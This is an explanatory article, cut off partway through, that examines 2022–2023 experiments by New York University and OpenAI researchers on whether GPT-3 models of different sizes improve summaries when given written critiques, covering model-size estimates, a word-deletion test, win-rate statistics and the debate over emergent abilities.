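# Did only the largest GPT-3 models use critiques to improve summaries? The 2022–2023 experiments

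## Background: from a written critique to a better summary

A language model can revise a piece of writing in response to a critique. A person or another model points out what is wrong with the first version, and the model is given the critique and writes a new version. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at New York University and at OpenAI, the company that built GPT-3, tried this on summaries. Both groups reported that model size mattered a great deal, but their findings differed in a way that is easy to miss.

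The New York researchers and OpenAI ran different experiments. The New York researchers compared models of different sizes only on a small artificial test, deleting certain words from a sentence, and used only the largest GPT-3 models for summaries. OpenAI compared several models on summaries, but ranked them by loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and did not report their sizes.

### The models and their sizes

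A language model predicts how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. The usual measure of its size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, with B standing for billion. Researchers can apply a model to a task by prompting it, which means writing instructions into the text it continues, or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the task. Only fine-tuning changes the parameters. The New York researchers got their refinements (the rewritten versions) by prompting models that OpenAI sold ready-made. OpenAI's researchers first fine-tuned their models on critiques and refinements that people had written.

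GPT-3 dates from 2020. OpenAI offered it as an online service in four versions named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, with size increasing in that order, as *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code* (2021) describes. OpenAI did not disclose the sizes. The usual figures come from EleutherAI, an open-source research group, which worked them out from the outside. OpenAI's original GPT-3 paper had given test scores for a series of models with stated parameter counts, so EleutherAI ran the four commercial models through the same tests and looked for the closest match. These are the results on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage:

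| Model on sale | Its score | Closest match in the GPT-3 paper | That model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 43.4% | 350 million parameters | 43.6% |
| Babbage | 54.5% | 1.3B | 54.7% |
| Curie | 68.5% | 6.7B | 67.4% |
| Davinci | 78.1% | 175B | 78.9% |

The match is close but not perfect. Curie's score falls between those of the 6.7B model and the next larger one, which had 13B parameters and scored 70.9%. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Ada scores almost three points below the model it is thought to match. EleutherAI called the evidence "pretty suggestive" but not "ironclad". Such errors hardly matter for a claim about 100 billion parameters, since even a 13B Curie would be far below that size. Davinci is the only one of the four anywhere near it. Its scores are very close to those of the 175B model and well above those of the 13B model, and the GPT-3 paper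 had no model between those two sizes.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), the first of the New York papers, used these estimates and acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI had not confirmed them. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) gave Babbage's size as 1B and left Ada's blank.

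Both papers also tested a second set of models, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and sold as text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-001. In 2022 Scheurer and colleagues called these models InstructGPT, after an OpenAI paper whose main models were trained with reinforcement learning. In 2023 they used the more accurate name FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy". FeedME is a simpler method in which OpenAI fine-tunes the model on demonstrations that people wrote and on model outputs that human labelers rated 7 out of 7. This description comes from OpenAI's index of its models, and *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) restates it for text-davinci-002, a later model in the line.

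Inferring the sizes of the FeedME models from what OpenAI has published takes one more step than it does for the original four models. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) accepts the outside estimates for the original four but says the sizes of the instruction-tuned versions are not publicly known. Calling text-davinci-001 a 175B model assumes that OpenAI built it on Davinci, which is likely. Outsiders can no longer run new tests on either set through the public service, because OpenAI scheduled both for withdrawal on January 4, 2024.

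### One critique, one refinement

OpenAI's study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), includes a complete example. The source text is a story about an odd, quiet king who gives no orders and does whatever needs doing himself. At the end, the narrator thanks him by name, revealing that he is Steve from the video game Minecraft. The task is to summarize the story's setting. The first answer places it in a medieval kingdom, adds a few remarks about the king and the narrator, and fails to mention Minecraft.

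The one-sentence critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The refinement is almost identical to the first answer, except that the medieval kingdom is now "in the video game Minecraft". The edit is small but takes more than copying, because the critique does not name the game. Anyone revising the summary has to find the name in the story, put it in the right place and leave the rest unchanged.

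This is a critique-conditioned refinement, because the reviser sees the critique. For a direct refinement, the model gets the same story and first answer and a request for a better answer, but no critique.

Direct refinement, in which the model rewrites its summary without a critique, is the control condition. If judges prefer summaries rewritten with critiques to the originals, the critiques may be the reason, but the model may also have done better simply because it had a second try with a draft in front of it. In the Minecraft case, a model that got no critique might still notice the last line of the story. The critique's contribution is the margin by which critique-conditioned refinements beat direct ones. If both beat the originals by the same amount, the experiment shows that rewriting helps but gives no evidence that critiques do.

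For this control, Scheurer and colleagues wrote two nearly identical prompts in 2022. Both contain a Reddit post, its title, the first summary and a request for an improved summary that is "coherent, accurate, concise, and detailed". One also contains the critique and a statement that incorporating it matters most.

It also matters who writes the critique. A person wrote it in the New York experiments, while in OpenAI's refinement experiments the same model wrote the summary, critiqued it and revised it. If a small model does badly in OpenAI's setup, it may have failed to find the flaw, or found it and failed to fix it.

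### Why anyone wanted critiques

The standard way to teach a model what people like is to ask someone which of two outputs is better. Scheurer and colleagues objected that each comparison conveys very little information. It carries at most one bit and leaves out the reason for the choice. The losing summary might have been wrong or vague, or it might have missed the point of the post.

A critique can be far more specific than any number of verdicts on which of two summaries is better. In one Reddit post used in the 2022 experiments, a woman suspected her boyfriend of lying about a visit to an old flame. The first summary was a single vague question. According to the critique, the summary should drop the word "committed", which the post did not emphasize, and add that the suspected visit came early in the relationship, that the boyfriend had already denied it, and that he had lied before.

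The extra detail in a critique takes time to write. Scheurer and colleagues timed their annotators in 2023 and found that comparing two summaries took about 62 seconds on average, while writing feedback on one took about 183. Judged on time alone, a critique has to be as useful as about three comparisons to be worth writing. Writing an ideal summary from scratch took about 196 seconds, so writing a critique instead saved little time. The hope was that a model could use the critique to write a good summary, and that fine-tuning on many such summaries would improve later first drafts. The New York group named this method Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF).

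Saunders and colleagues instead wanted critiques to help human evaluators notice flaws they would otherwise miss, because they expected models to take on work that people find hard to check. They used refinement as another way to test the quality of a critique, by seeing whether it led to a better answer.

### Keeping score

A model that samples its words with some randomness will write something different each time, so researchers often use best-of-N, which means generating N candidates and keeping the one that a scoring method ranks highest. If one refinement in five is good, eight independent attempts have a $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83%, chance of including at least one good one. But this only helps if the scoring method can pick out the good one.

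The scoring method may be a model too. Saunders and colleagues had their model judge whether a critique was helpful, and computed the score from the probabilities that it gave to the two possible answers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}] + \Pr[\text{No}]}$$

If the probability is 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the score is 0.75. Researchers can apply best-of-N to critiques, refinements or new summaries written from scratch. If one method in a comparison keeps the best of eight attempts and the other gets only one, some of the difference in results will come from the selection.

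The studies mostly compare two methods by win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one method's output, with a tie counted as half a win. Ties are common, partly because a model without a critique often returns the first summary unchanged. If judges compare 100 pairs and prefer the new method in 46, the old one in 44 and neither in 10, the new method's win rate is (46 + 5) / 100, or 51%. A rate of 50% means the judges had no preference overall.

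Another 100 posts would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error is an estimate of how much such numbers typically vary from sample to sample. For a win rate $p$ over $n$ comparisons it is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{100}} \approx 0.05$$

or five percentage points. (Ties make it slightly smaller.) This is close to a real case. In 2022 Scheurer and colleagues reported a win rate of 51.0 ± 5.0% on 100 posts for their fine-tuned model against summaries by the Reddit users themselves. A common rule of thumb takes two standard errors in each direction as the plausible range, which here runs from 41% to 61%. The model's summaries could be a fair bit worse than the human ones, or a fair bit better. Halving the standard error would take four times as many posts.

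The ± figures and error bars in the New York and OpenAI papers show one standard error, so 95% intervals would be about twice as wide. The benefit of a critique over a direct refinement is a difference between two win rates, which is less certain than either rate alone. If each rate has a standard error of five points and they come from separate samples, the difference has a standard error of about seven points.

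### Three claims that are easy to merge

Scheurer and colleagues wrote in 2022 that "only large language models (175B parameters)" accurately incorporate feedback. Two months later Saunders and colleagues reported that refinement improves with scale, "with small models showing no improvement". Anyone who reads those two sentences together could take away any of the following:

1. Large models follow a correction more accurately than small ones.
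2. Only large models improve their summaries when they get a critique.
3. The change comes near 100 billion parameters.

Following a correction is the simplest of these to test, because researchers can tell each model exactly what to change and count how often it does so. The word-deletion test works this way, and only the 175B models got a substantial share of its sentences right. It used exact-match scoring, which counts an output as correct only if it is identical to the target.

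Improving a summary is a more open-ended task because there is no single right answer. A model can ignore half of a critique and still produce a better summary, or follow a bad critique and produce a worse one. A model that fails an exact-match test because of a stray comma might still be able to add that a story takes place in Minecraft. To show that only large models gain from critiques, researchers need to test models of several sizes on actual summaries, with direct refinements from each model as the control. OpenAI's experiment with five models has this general design.

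Estimating a size threshold, meaning a parameter count below which models gain nothing from critiques and above which they do, takes still more evidence. To place it near 100 billion, researchers would need to test models on the same task, with known parameter counts fairly close to that figure, both above and below it. Even if small models gained nothing from critiques and large ones gained a lot, the threshold could be at 10 billion or 150 billion. The benefit might also grow so gradually with size that there is no threshold.

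## The word-deletion test: the only comparison by parameter count

In the word-deletion test, Scheurer and colleagues showed each model a sentence containing insults and told it which ones to remove. They ran the test in 2022 to choose a model for the rest of their work, and again in 2023. The test is their only evidence for the claim that small GPT-3 models cannot use feedback.

### The task

A program built the sentences. It drew between one and ten words at random from a list of 25 offensive ones and added the words "nice person". The prompt then named one, two or three of the insults to remove. The researchers printed one example, which has these parts:

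| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Opening | In this text, many toxic and offensive words are used: |
| Sentence to edit | You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot. |
| Feedback | The ideal text should remove the word jerk, but otherwise be unchanged: |
| Start of the answer | You are |
| Target | such a nice person and an idiot. |

The model gets the first four parts as one text and has to continue it from the second "You are". Every sentence contains "nice person", so what remains makes sense even when the instruction is to remove all the insults.

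The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model adds the most probable token (a word or piece of a word) at every step, so each prompt produced a single answer, with no random variation or best-of-N selection. The answer ended at a line break or after 200 tokens. The researchers scored it by exact match, so an answer with one stray character scored no higher than one that kept the wrong insult.

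### The scores

These are the percentages of exact matches in both years, with their standard errors. The sizes are the outside estimates for the original models.

| Models | Year | Ada (350M) | Babbage (1.3B) | Curie (6.7B) | Davinci (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2022 | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 1.1 ± 0.3 | 8.7 ± 0.8 | 38.5 ± 1.3 |
| FeedME | 2022 | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 5.4 ± 0.6 | 35.6 ± 1.3 |
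| GPT-3 | 2023 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 0.7 | 38.5 ± 1.3 |
| FeedME | 2023 | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 2.2 ± 0.4 | 6.0 ± 0.6 | 35.8 ± 1.3 |

*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), another version of the 2022 paper, gives the same scores rounded to whole percentages. The scores barely changed between 2022 and the 2023 repeat. Because the repeat used the same prompt, models and scoring rule, it shows that the result is stable but doesn't test it in a new way.

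Neither paper gives the total number of test items, but the design implies one. The researchers generated 50 sentences for each number of insults from one to ten, and a sentence cannot lose more insults than it has. Sentences with one insult allow one size of deletion, sentences with two allow two, and the eight longer kinds allow three each:

$$(1 + 2 + 8 \times 3) \times 50 = 27 \times 50 = 1{,}350$$

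This is an inference, but it fits the reported standard errors. For a score of 38.5% on 1,350 items, the usual formula gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.385 \times 0.615}{1350}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 points, which is the figure in the table. If each of the 500 sentences had come with only one instruction, the standard error would have been about 2.2 points.

On that count, the original Davinci got about 520 of the 1,350 items right in 2022, Curie about 117, Babbage 15 and Ada 13 or 14. The gap between Davinci and Curie is about 20 times its standard error, so luck in the choice of sentences cannot explain it. But the standard error covers only that kind of luck. The items all share one sentence pattern, one list of insults and, as far as the printed example shows, one phrasing of the instruction, so the test doesn't show how the models would have done with a different phrasing.

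Davinci also failed more than 60% of the items, on a task that most people would find trivial. The printed example may explain some of the failures. Deleting only the word "jerk" would leave "You are such a, and a nice person, and an idiot", so it is reasonable to expect the model to do some tidying that the instruction does not mention. But the target also lacks the comma after "person", which the instruction gave no reason to remove. A model that wrote "such a nice person, and an idiot." would have followed the feedback but received no credit if the scoring program used the target as printed.

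Scheurer and colleagues printed the same example in both years without commenting on the comma. It could be a slip in the write-up that never affected the scores, or it could come from a rule in the program, such as using commas only in lists of three or more. Such a rule would affect the 150 items (one in nine) that have exactly two descriptions left after the deletion. The group released code with its 2023 paper, which would settle the question if it includes this test. Until someone checks, the comma doesn't show that the test was faulty, but it is a reason not to treat 38.5% as a precise measure of how often Davinci could follow the instruction.

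Training the models to follow instructions did not help. The FeedME version of Davinci scored about three points below the original in both years, but the gap was only roughly one and a half standard errors and could be chance. The FeedME version of Curie also did worse than the original both times, while those of the two smallest models did very slightly better. This is surprising because the test consists of an instruction. Possibly the prompt looks more like a document that breaks off mid-sentence than a request, which suits a model trained only to continue text. In 2023 the researchers still chose the FeedME version of Davinci for their summaries because of its instruction training.

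### From deleting insults to using feedback

The researchers described this result in increasingly broad terms. Directly under the 2023 table, they wrote that only the 175B models followed the feedback a "non-negligible" amount of the time, which is fair if 8% counts as negligible. The paper's section on summaries then starts from the premise that "large LMs can leverage language feedback". In a blog post, *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, they went beyond what the table supports by calling learning from language feedback a capability that "only emerges in the largest (175B) GPT-3 models".

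The feedback in this test names the exact change to make, whereas a critique usually leaves more to the reviser, as in the Minecraft example. This makes deleting a word easier than revising a summary, but requiring an exact match makes it harder. Success or failure at deletion is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would revise a summary.

The papers also report no control condition in which the models were given the sentences without the feedback. This hardly matters for the largest model, because the sentences alone don't indicate which insults to remove, and guessing would not get it to 38.5%.

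The missing control matters more for the smaller models, because a model can score points on this test without reading the feedback. In three of the 27 combinations, the instruction removes every insult, so the target should be just "such a nice person." A program that gave this answer to every prompt would be right on 150 of the 1,350 items, or 11%. (This too is an inference from the design.) None of the models below 175B scored that high in either year. Curie's 8.7% might come from following the feedback on a small share of the sentences or from a tendency to write something polite whatever the instruction, and an average over all the items can't distinguish the two. This objection doesn't apply to Davinci, because even if it got all 150 of those items right, it must also have got about 370 of the other 1,200 right.

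The same group later used a suitable control in its work on code. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) gave faulty programs to a 6.1B model, slightly smaller than Curie, with either the feedback people had written for those programs or unrelated feedback. The model repaired more programs with the feedback written for them. This journal paper reuses the title of the 2022 version but leaves the word-deletion test out of its main text.

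The researchers tested four models, with none between 6.7B and 175B parameters, a 26-fold gap. "Only the largest" therefore means the largest of those four, and the test can't show where in that gap any change occurs.

### How exact match can turn a steady gain into a jump

Under exact match, a model's per-token accuracy can improve a lot while its score stays near zero, and then a further improvement raises the score quickly.

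The effect is easy to calculate for a simplified case. Suppose the target has $L$ tokens, the model has the same chance $p$ of getting each one right, and its mistakes are independent of one another. Then

$$\text{exact-match score} = p^L \qquad \text{and so} \qquad p = (\text{exact-match score})^{1/L}$$

The printed target is about eight tokens long. The average item keeps about four insults besides "nice person", which comes to roughly 20 tokens. Applied to the 2022 scores of the original GPT-3 models, the formula gives these per-token accuracies:

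| Model | Exact match | Per token, if the target has 10 tokens | Per token, if it has 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (350M) | 1.0% | 63% | 79% |
| Babbage (1.3B) | 1.1% | 64% | 80% |
| Curie (6.7B) | 8.7% | 78% | 89% |
| Davinci (175B) | 38.5% | 91% | 95% |

The exact-match score more than quadruples from Curie to Davinci. For a ten-token answer, that corresponds to a rise in per-token accuracy from 78% to 91%. Per-token accuracy rises by about as much from Babbage to Curie, although model size increases only fivefold there, compared with 26-fold from Curie to Davinci. Measured this way, the largest model shows no unusual jump.

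The independence assumption is certainly wrong in detail. Once a model has written a wrong word, it continues from that word, so mistakes come in clusters. The real targets also vary in length, from the four words "such a nice person" to a list of ten descriptions. Greedy decoding adds a threshold, since a small rise in the probability of the right token, say from 45% to 55%, can flip the output from wrong to right. So the percentages in the table are not estimates of the models' real accuracy, but they do show that steady improvement could produce scores like those Scheurer and colleagues reported.

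### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made this argument about a whole class of results. An emergent ability usually means one that small models lack and larger ones have. Such abilities are interesting because they seem to appear suddenly, at sizes nobody predicted. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness often comes from the metric, and that the curve becomes smooth if researchers score the model's outputs with a measure that gives partial credit.

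One of their examples was arithmetic with GPT-3 models, the same family as in the word-deletion test. When only a fully correct answer counted, performance seemed to jump, especially on problems with long answers. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that a metric based on the sequence of digits in addition problems showed gradual improvement instead. The suddenness of emergent abilities is still contested, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which gives exact match as an example of a metric that shows sharp jumps.

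If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, this result is no reason to think that a new ability appeared somewhere between Curie and Davinci, but small models are still bad at deleting insults. Curie got less than a quarter as many sentences right as Davinci, so Davinci is the better choice for anyone who needs correct sentences.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues, however, that the choice of metric depends partly on what counts as mastering the task, and word deletion illustrates this well. A model that ignored the feedback and copied the example sentence unchanged would include every word of the target in the right order, so it would score highly on many partial-credit measures. Those scores could rise smoothly as models got better at copying, even if the ability to follow the instruction appeared all at once. It would be more informative to count separately how many of the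 named insults the model removed and how many of the other words it kept, but Scheurer and colleagues reported neither figure.

Other researchers have found jumps that remain on continuous metrics. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models saved at different points in their training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer and the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the model's probabilities. All three measures started to improve only once the model's pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that appear together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Those models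 were small, so if the finding is right, sudden changes do not require close to 175B parameters.

A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), rejects the idea that emergent abilities "evaporate" under a different metric and cites tasks such as modular arithmetic and French-English translation as counterexamples. It also criticizes the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence. In effect, this score divides the total rise in performance by the median step from one model to the next. If four models reach 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task, the score is (90 − 5) / 10 = 8.5, which is below the cutoff for emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

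The same calculation on the 2022 word-deletion results gives about 4.9 for the original GPT-3 models and 11.7 for the FeedME models. The two sets of results look much alike, and most of the difference between these figures comes from the step between Babbage and Curie, which is 7.6 points in one set and 2.9 in the other. With only four models, this statistic is too unstable to show whether the rise was sudden.

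More measurements on the same four models would have helped. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds across different metrics, prompts and subsets of the test, and if there is evidence of a mechanism. Scheurer and colleagues published one metric and one average per model. Separate scores for each number of insults would have shown whether Curie failed only on the long sentences. The researchers could also have used a continuous metric by measuring the probability that each model gave to the deletion targets, as they did in 2023 for the 175B model and various sets of summaries.

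They could also have put a few solved examples in the prompt, since the printed version contains none. This might have mattered a good deal for the smaller models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* discusses work by Lu and colleagues, who concluded that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt).

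Even a jump that passed all these checks might not be due to model size. Du and colleagues tied the tipping points they found to loss, and a smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it trains on enough additional text.

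## The 100-post summarization pilot of 2022

After the word-deletion test, Scheurer and colleagues used only 175B models, so their first experiment on real summaries can't show whether critiques would have helped smaller models such as Curie and Babbage less, or not at all.

Adding a smaller model would have taken little extra work, because the researchers already had the posts, first summaries and critiques and could have sent the same prompts to Curie. Most of that work would have been judging the results.

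### From 100 posts to a fine-tuned model

The posts came from a Reddit dataset that OpenAI had used in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models on people's choices between pairs of summaries. The human summaries were the short ones that users had included with their own posts.

The researchers had the FeedME version of Davinci summarize 100 posts, and two of them wrote critiques of the summaries. The same model was then given each post with its summary and critique, and it wrote 20 refinements of each summary. Each attempt was limited to 48 tokens, or roughly 35 to 40 words, and if the limit cut a sentence short, the researchers deleted the fragment.

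To choose one refinement out of 20, they used text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $f$ is the list for the critique and $r$ the list for a refinement, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(f, r) = \frac{f \cdot r}{\lVert f \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers kept the refinement with the highest similarity to the critique, because a critique often describes what a better summary would contain. If the critique is that the summary should mention the couple's seven months together, a refinement that mentions them should score higher than one that doesn't.

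The method makes less sense when the critique asks for a deletion. A critique that says to drop the word "committed" contains that word, so a refinement might score higher for keeping it. The method's success also seems to depend on who writes the critiques, since it did no better than a random choice when Scheurer and colleagues tried it in 2023 on critiques by hired annotators.

In the last step, the researchers fine-tuned the original Davinci, because OpenAI did not yet let customers fine-tune the FeedME model. They trained it on the 100 posts, each paired with its chosen refinement. They left out the first summaries and the critiques because they wanted the model to write a better first draft. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of Davinci on the first summaries of the same posts. Then they tested both models on 100 new posts.

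### One post and its five summaries

In one of the posts, a woman's boyfriend has invited her to spend Mother's Day with his parents. The first summary includes the invitation and her unease, with the explanation that she doesn't want to suggest she will be their daughter one day. It ends with the question of whether this is too soon or she is overthinking it.

According to the critique, the summary is mostly correct but should include two more points. The first is that the woman is uneasy partly because the relationship is just starting and the couple haven't talked about a future together. The second is that her boyfriend invited her partly because she can't spend the day with her own mother.

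The model changed the first summary when given the critique, but otherwise returned it with only a capital letter added at the start. One refinement, picked at random from the 20, says the couple "haven't talked about their relationship yet", a slightly garbled version of the first point. It omits the mother and adds that the woman should go because it would be a good opportunity to get to know the parents, advice found in neither the first summary nor the critique.

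The refinement closest to the critique is better. It explains that the couple haven't discussed a future together and adds that the woman can't be with her own mother. It still doesn't mention that the relationship is new, or connect her mother's absence with the invitation. It also drops the closing question about whether this is too soon, which is arguably the point of the post. The woman's own summary keeps that question and mentions that the couple have been together for eight months.

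With a limit of 48 tokens, the model can't add everything a critique asks for and also keep everything from the first summary. A judge could reasonably prefer the first summary even if the refinement follows the critique fairly well, so the researchers needed to measure separately which summaries people prefer and whether the refinements incorporate the critiques.

### Did the critiques improve the summaries?

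Two researchers who had written none of the critiques ranked five summaries of each post: the first summary, a direct refinement, a randomly chosen critique-conditioned refinement, the best of 20 such refinements by similarity, and the Reddit user's own summary. They saw the post but not the critique, so they could not favor a refinement merely for following the critique.

Direct refinements had a win rate of 50.3% against the first summaries, compared with 60.5% for critique-conditioned refinements and 67.0 ± 3.1% for the best of 20. The best of 20 also did slightly better than the Reddit users' own summaries, with a win rate of 54.0 ± 3.5%, while the first summaries had a win rate of only 39.3 ± 3.4% against them.

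The ten-point gap between 50.3% and 60.5% is the fairest estimate of what the critiques added, because the 67.0% also reflects the choice among 20 candidates. The researchers could have separated the two effects by generating 20 direct refinements and choosing the one most similar to the critique, but they did not report doing so.

The ten-point gap is probably based on about 200 comparisons, most likely because the two researchers each ranked the summaries of all 100 posts. If a tie counts as half a win, 100 comparisons can only produce multiples of half a percent, so neither 50.3% nor 39.3% is possible. With 200 comparisons, 50.25% and 39.25% are both possible, and they round to the reported figures. The reported standard errors also fit a sample of about 200.

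In that case the standard errors are probably too small, because a second opinion on the same post adds less information than a new post would. If the two judges always agreed, the real sample would be 100, and the standard error on 67.0% would be about 4.7 points instead of 3.1. Treating the two win rates as independent, the standard error on the ten-point gap is about five points with 200 comparisons and seven with 100, so the gap is roughly one and a half to two standard errors. The rates aren't really independent, since both come from the same posts, and the correct figure depends on the post-by-post results. The gap is decent evidence that critiques helped, but it is some way short of conclusive.

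The control has another problem. Many direct refinements, as in the Mother's Day example, were copies of the first summary and so tied with it. The 50.3% therefore doesn't show that a second try without a critique is useless, because in those cases the model never made one. A request to change something, without saying what, might have been a better control, because it would have shown how much of the gain came from the content of the critique and how much from getting the model to rewrite at all.

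The second measurement deals with content more directly. One researcher checked whether the refinements took up at least one point from each critique. The best-of-20 refinements did so 72.0 ± 4.5% of the time, against 15.0 ± 3.6% for direct refinements. The 95% intervals are about 63–81% and 8–22%, so chance can't explain the difference, and the model was using the critiques.

But taking up one point is an easy standard to meet, since these critiques often made several. In another example, a 19-year-old woman is unsure about a man of 21 who is polite but not romantic. According to the critique, the summary should mention that they have been together for seven months, that he is not passionate and doesn't want sex, that she is frustrated, and that she thinks she is in love. The chosen refinement says that the two are dating and that she is frustrated because she wants more than he will give.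 It would still count as a success, although it omits how long they have been together, that he doesn't want sex, and that she thinks she is in love. The 72% was also measured on refinements that the researchers had selected for their similarity to the critique, which should raise this particular measure.

### How human is "roughly human-level"?

For the fine-tuned models, a single researcher ranked summaries of the 100 new posts. These are the win rates against the Reddit users' own summaries, with 95% intervals worked out from the reported standard errors:

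| Model | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Davinci | 19.0 ± 3.9% | 11–27% |
| FeedME version of Davinci | 35.0 ± 4.8% | 26–44% |
| Davinci fine-tuned on first summaries | 44.0 ± 5.0% | 34–54% |
| Davinci fine-tuned on refinements | 51.0 ± 5.0% | 41–61% |

Scheurer and colleagues concluded that their method had brought a GPT-3 model to "roughly human-level summarization ability" with only 100 samples of human feedback. The last row is consistent with that, but its interval is wide. The interval in the row above, for the model fine-tuned on first summaries, also includes 50%. If that is enough to call a model roughly human-level, then this model qualifies too, even though it never benefited from a critique.

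Most of the improvement over the original Davinci came from fine-tuning without critiques. Fine-tuning on 100 uncorrected summaries raised its win rate from 19% to 44%, and using refinements instead added another seven percentage points. In a direct comparison between the two fine-tuned models, the one trained on refinements had a win rate of 57.0 ± 5.0% (95% interval 47–67%). If the judge had no real preference between them, a result at least this far from 50% would occur about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 57%, the researchers would have needed about 400 posts.

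None of these intervals accounts for the choice of judge. Another judge might care more or less about detail, and would apply that preference to all 100 posts. The judge was also an author of the paper and knew what it was meant to show. Hiding the names of the methods would have helped only partly, because the wording of the summaries can reveal which method produced them. The Reddit users tend to write in the first person and rather carelessly, while many of the model's refinements refer to "the author" or "the original poster". There is no sign that anyone judged unfairly, and the researchers said in a footnote that they planned larger evaluations to confirm these initial findings.

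The human summaries were written by Reddit users, who add them quickly at the end of their posts, and they are not especially hard to beat. When Scheurer and colleagues paid people to write summaries for their next study, judges preferred those to the Reddit users' own 72.0 ± 3.2% of the time. A model that matches the Reddit users could therefore still be much worse than a person making an effort.

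A model with far fewer than 175B parameters can also beat the Reddit users. In 2020 OpenAI trained a 6.7B model, about the estimated size of Curie, whose summaries people preferred to the users' own 70% of the time. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* puts the figure at 65% after adjusting for length, since judges tend to like longer summaries. The 65% and 51% figures are not directly comparable because the judges were different people. The OpenAI model also learned from far more human judgments; the dataset OpenAI released with the paper has more than 64,000 comparisons. Since a 6.7B model did this well, good summaries from a 175B model are not in themselves evidence that size was what mattered. The result does not show whether a 6.7B model can use a critique.

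The adjustment for length also matters for the pilot. In the example about the boyfriend and the old flame, the first summary has 15 words and the chosen refinement has 40. Critiques about missing details tend to make summaries longer, so some of the judges' preference for refinements may be a preference for length. But the Mother's Day refinement is shorter than the original, so length can't fully explain the preference.

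### Do critiques help most when the summary is poor?

The researchers also sorted the results by the initial summary's rank. When it ranked fourth out of five, critique-conditioned refinements had a win rate of 83.0 ± 3.9% against it, compared with 49.0 ± 5.4% for direct refinements. When it ranked second, direct refinements did better, with a win rate of 31.25 ± 5.8% compared with 7.8 ± 4.0% for critique-conditioned ones. Scheurer and colleagues found this intuitive, because a bad summary leaves more room for improvement.

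These numbers are poor evidence for that, though it may well be true. The researchers had no separate measure of how good the first summary was. They called it poor when it ranked low against the other four summaries, which included the refinements. A summary in fourth place ranks below three of the other four, so their win rates against it must average about 75%, allowing for ties. For a summary in second place, the average must be about 25%. Any set of methods, even useless ones, would appear to do better on "poor" summaries when the summaries are sorted this way.

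Copies also distort the comparison between refinements with and without critiques, which looks more informative because both start from the same first summaries. If critiques were worthless, a critique-conditioned refinement would be just another summary of random quality, with a 50% win rate against the original over all posts. If the direct refinement were always a copy of the original, it would tie every time and so have a 50% win rate on any subset of posts. The critique-conditioned refinement's win rate would depend on the subset. It would be 100% on posts where the judge ranked the original and its copy last, but only a third on posts where just one of the three other summaries beat the original.

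So worthless critiques would produce the same reversal that the researchers reported, in which critiques appeared to help poor summaries a great deal and harm good ones. The real direct refinements were not always copies, and the critiques probably had some value, given the ten-point advantage across all posts. The sorted results add little evidence beyond that advantage.

Smaller models usually write worse first drafts, so if critiques help most on poor summaries, a small model revising its own work would have more to gain from them, provided it could follow them. To test this, the researchers would have needed someone to rate the first summaries before seeing any alternatives, and then to compare the refinements among summaries of similar quality.

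## The 5,000-post study of 2023

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues ran a study fifty times as large as the pilot. They paid annotators to write 5,000 critiques and judge the results, two tasks the researchers had done themselves the year before. The study again used only the 175B FeedME model to write refinements, so it had no smaller model for comparison.

### The method in equations

In 2023 Scheurer and colleagues derived ILF, the pilot's recipe of critiques, refinements, selection and fine-tuning, from a more general goal.

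Let $c$ be the context, here a Reddit post with its title, and $x_1$ a possible summary of it. Let $R(x_1|c)$ be the reward, a number that is higher for better summaries. An ideal model would write each summary with a probability that depends on its reward:

$$p^*_c(x_1) \propto \exp(\beta R(x_1|c))$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model favors good summaries. If $\beta$ is zero, all summaries are equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of the best one approaches 1.

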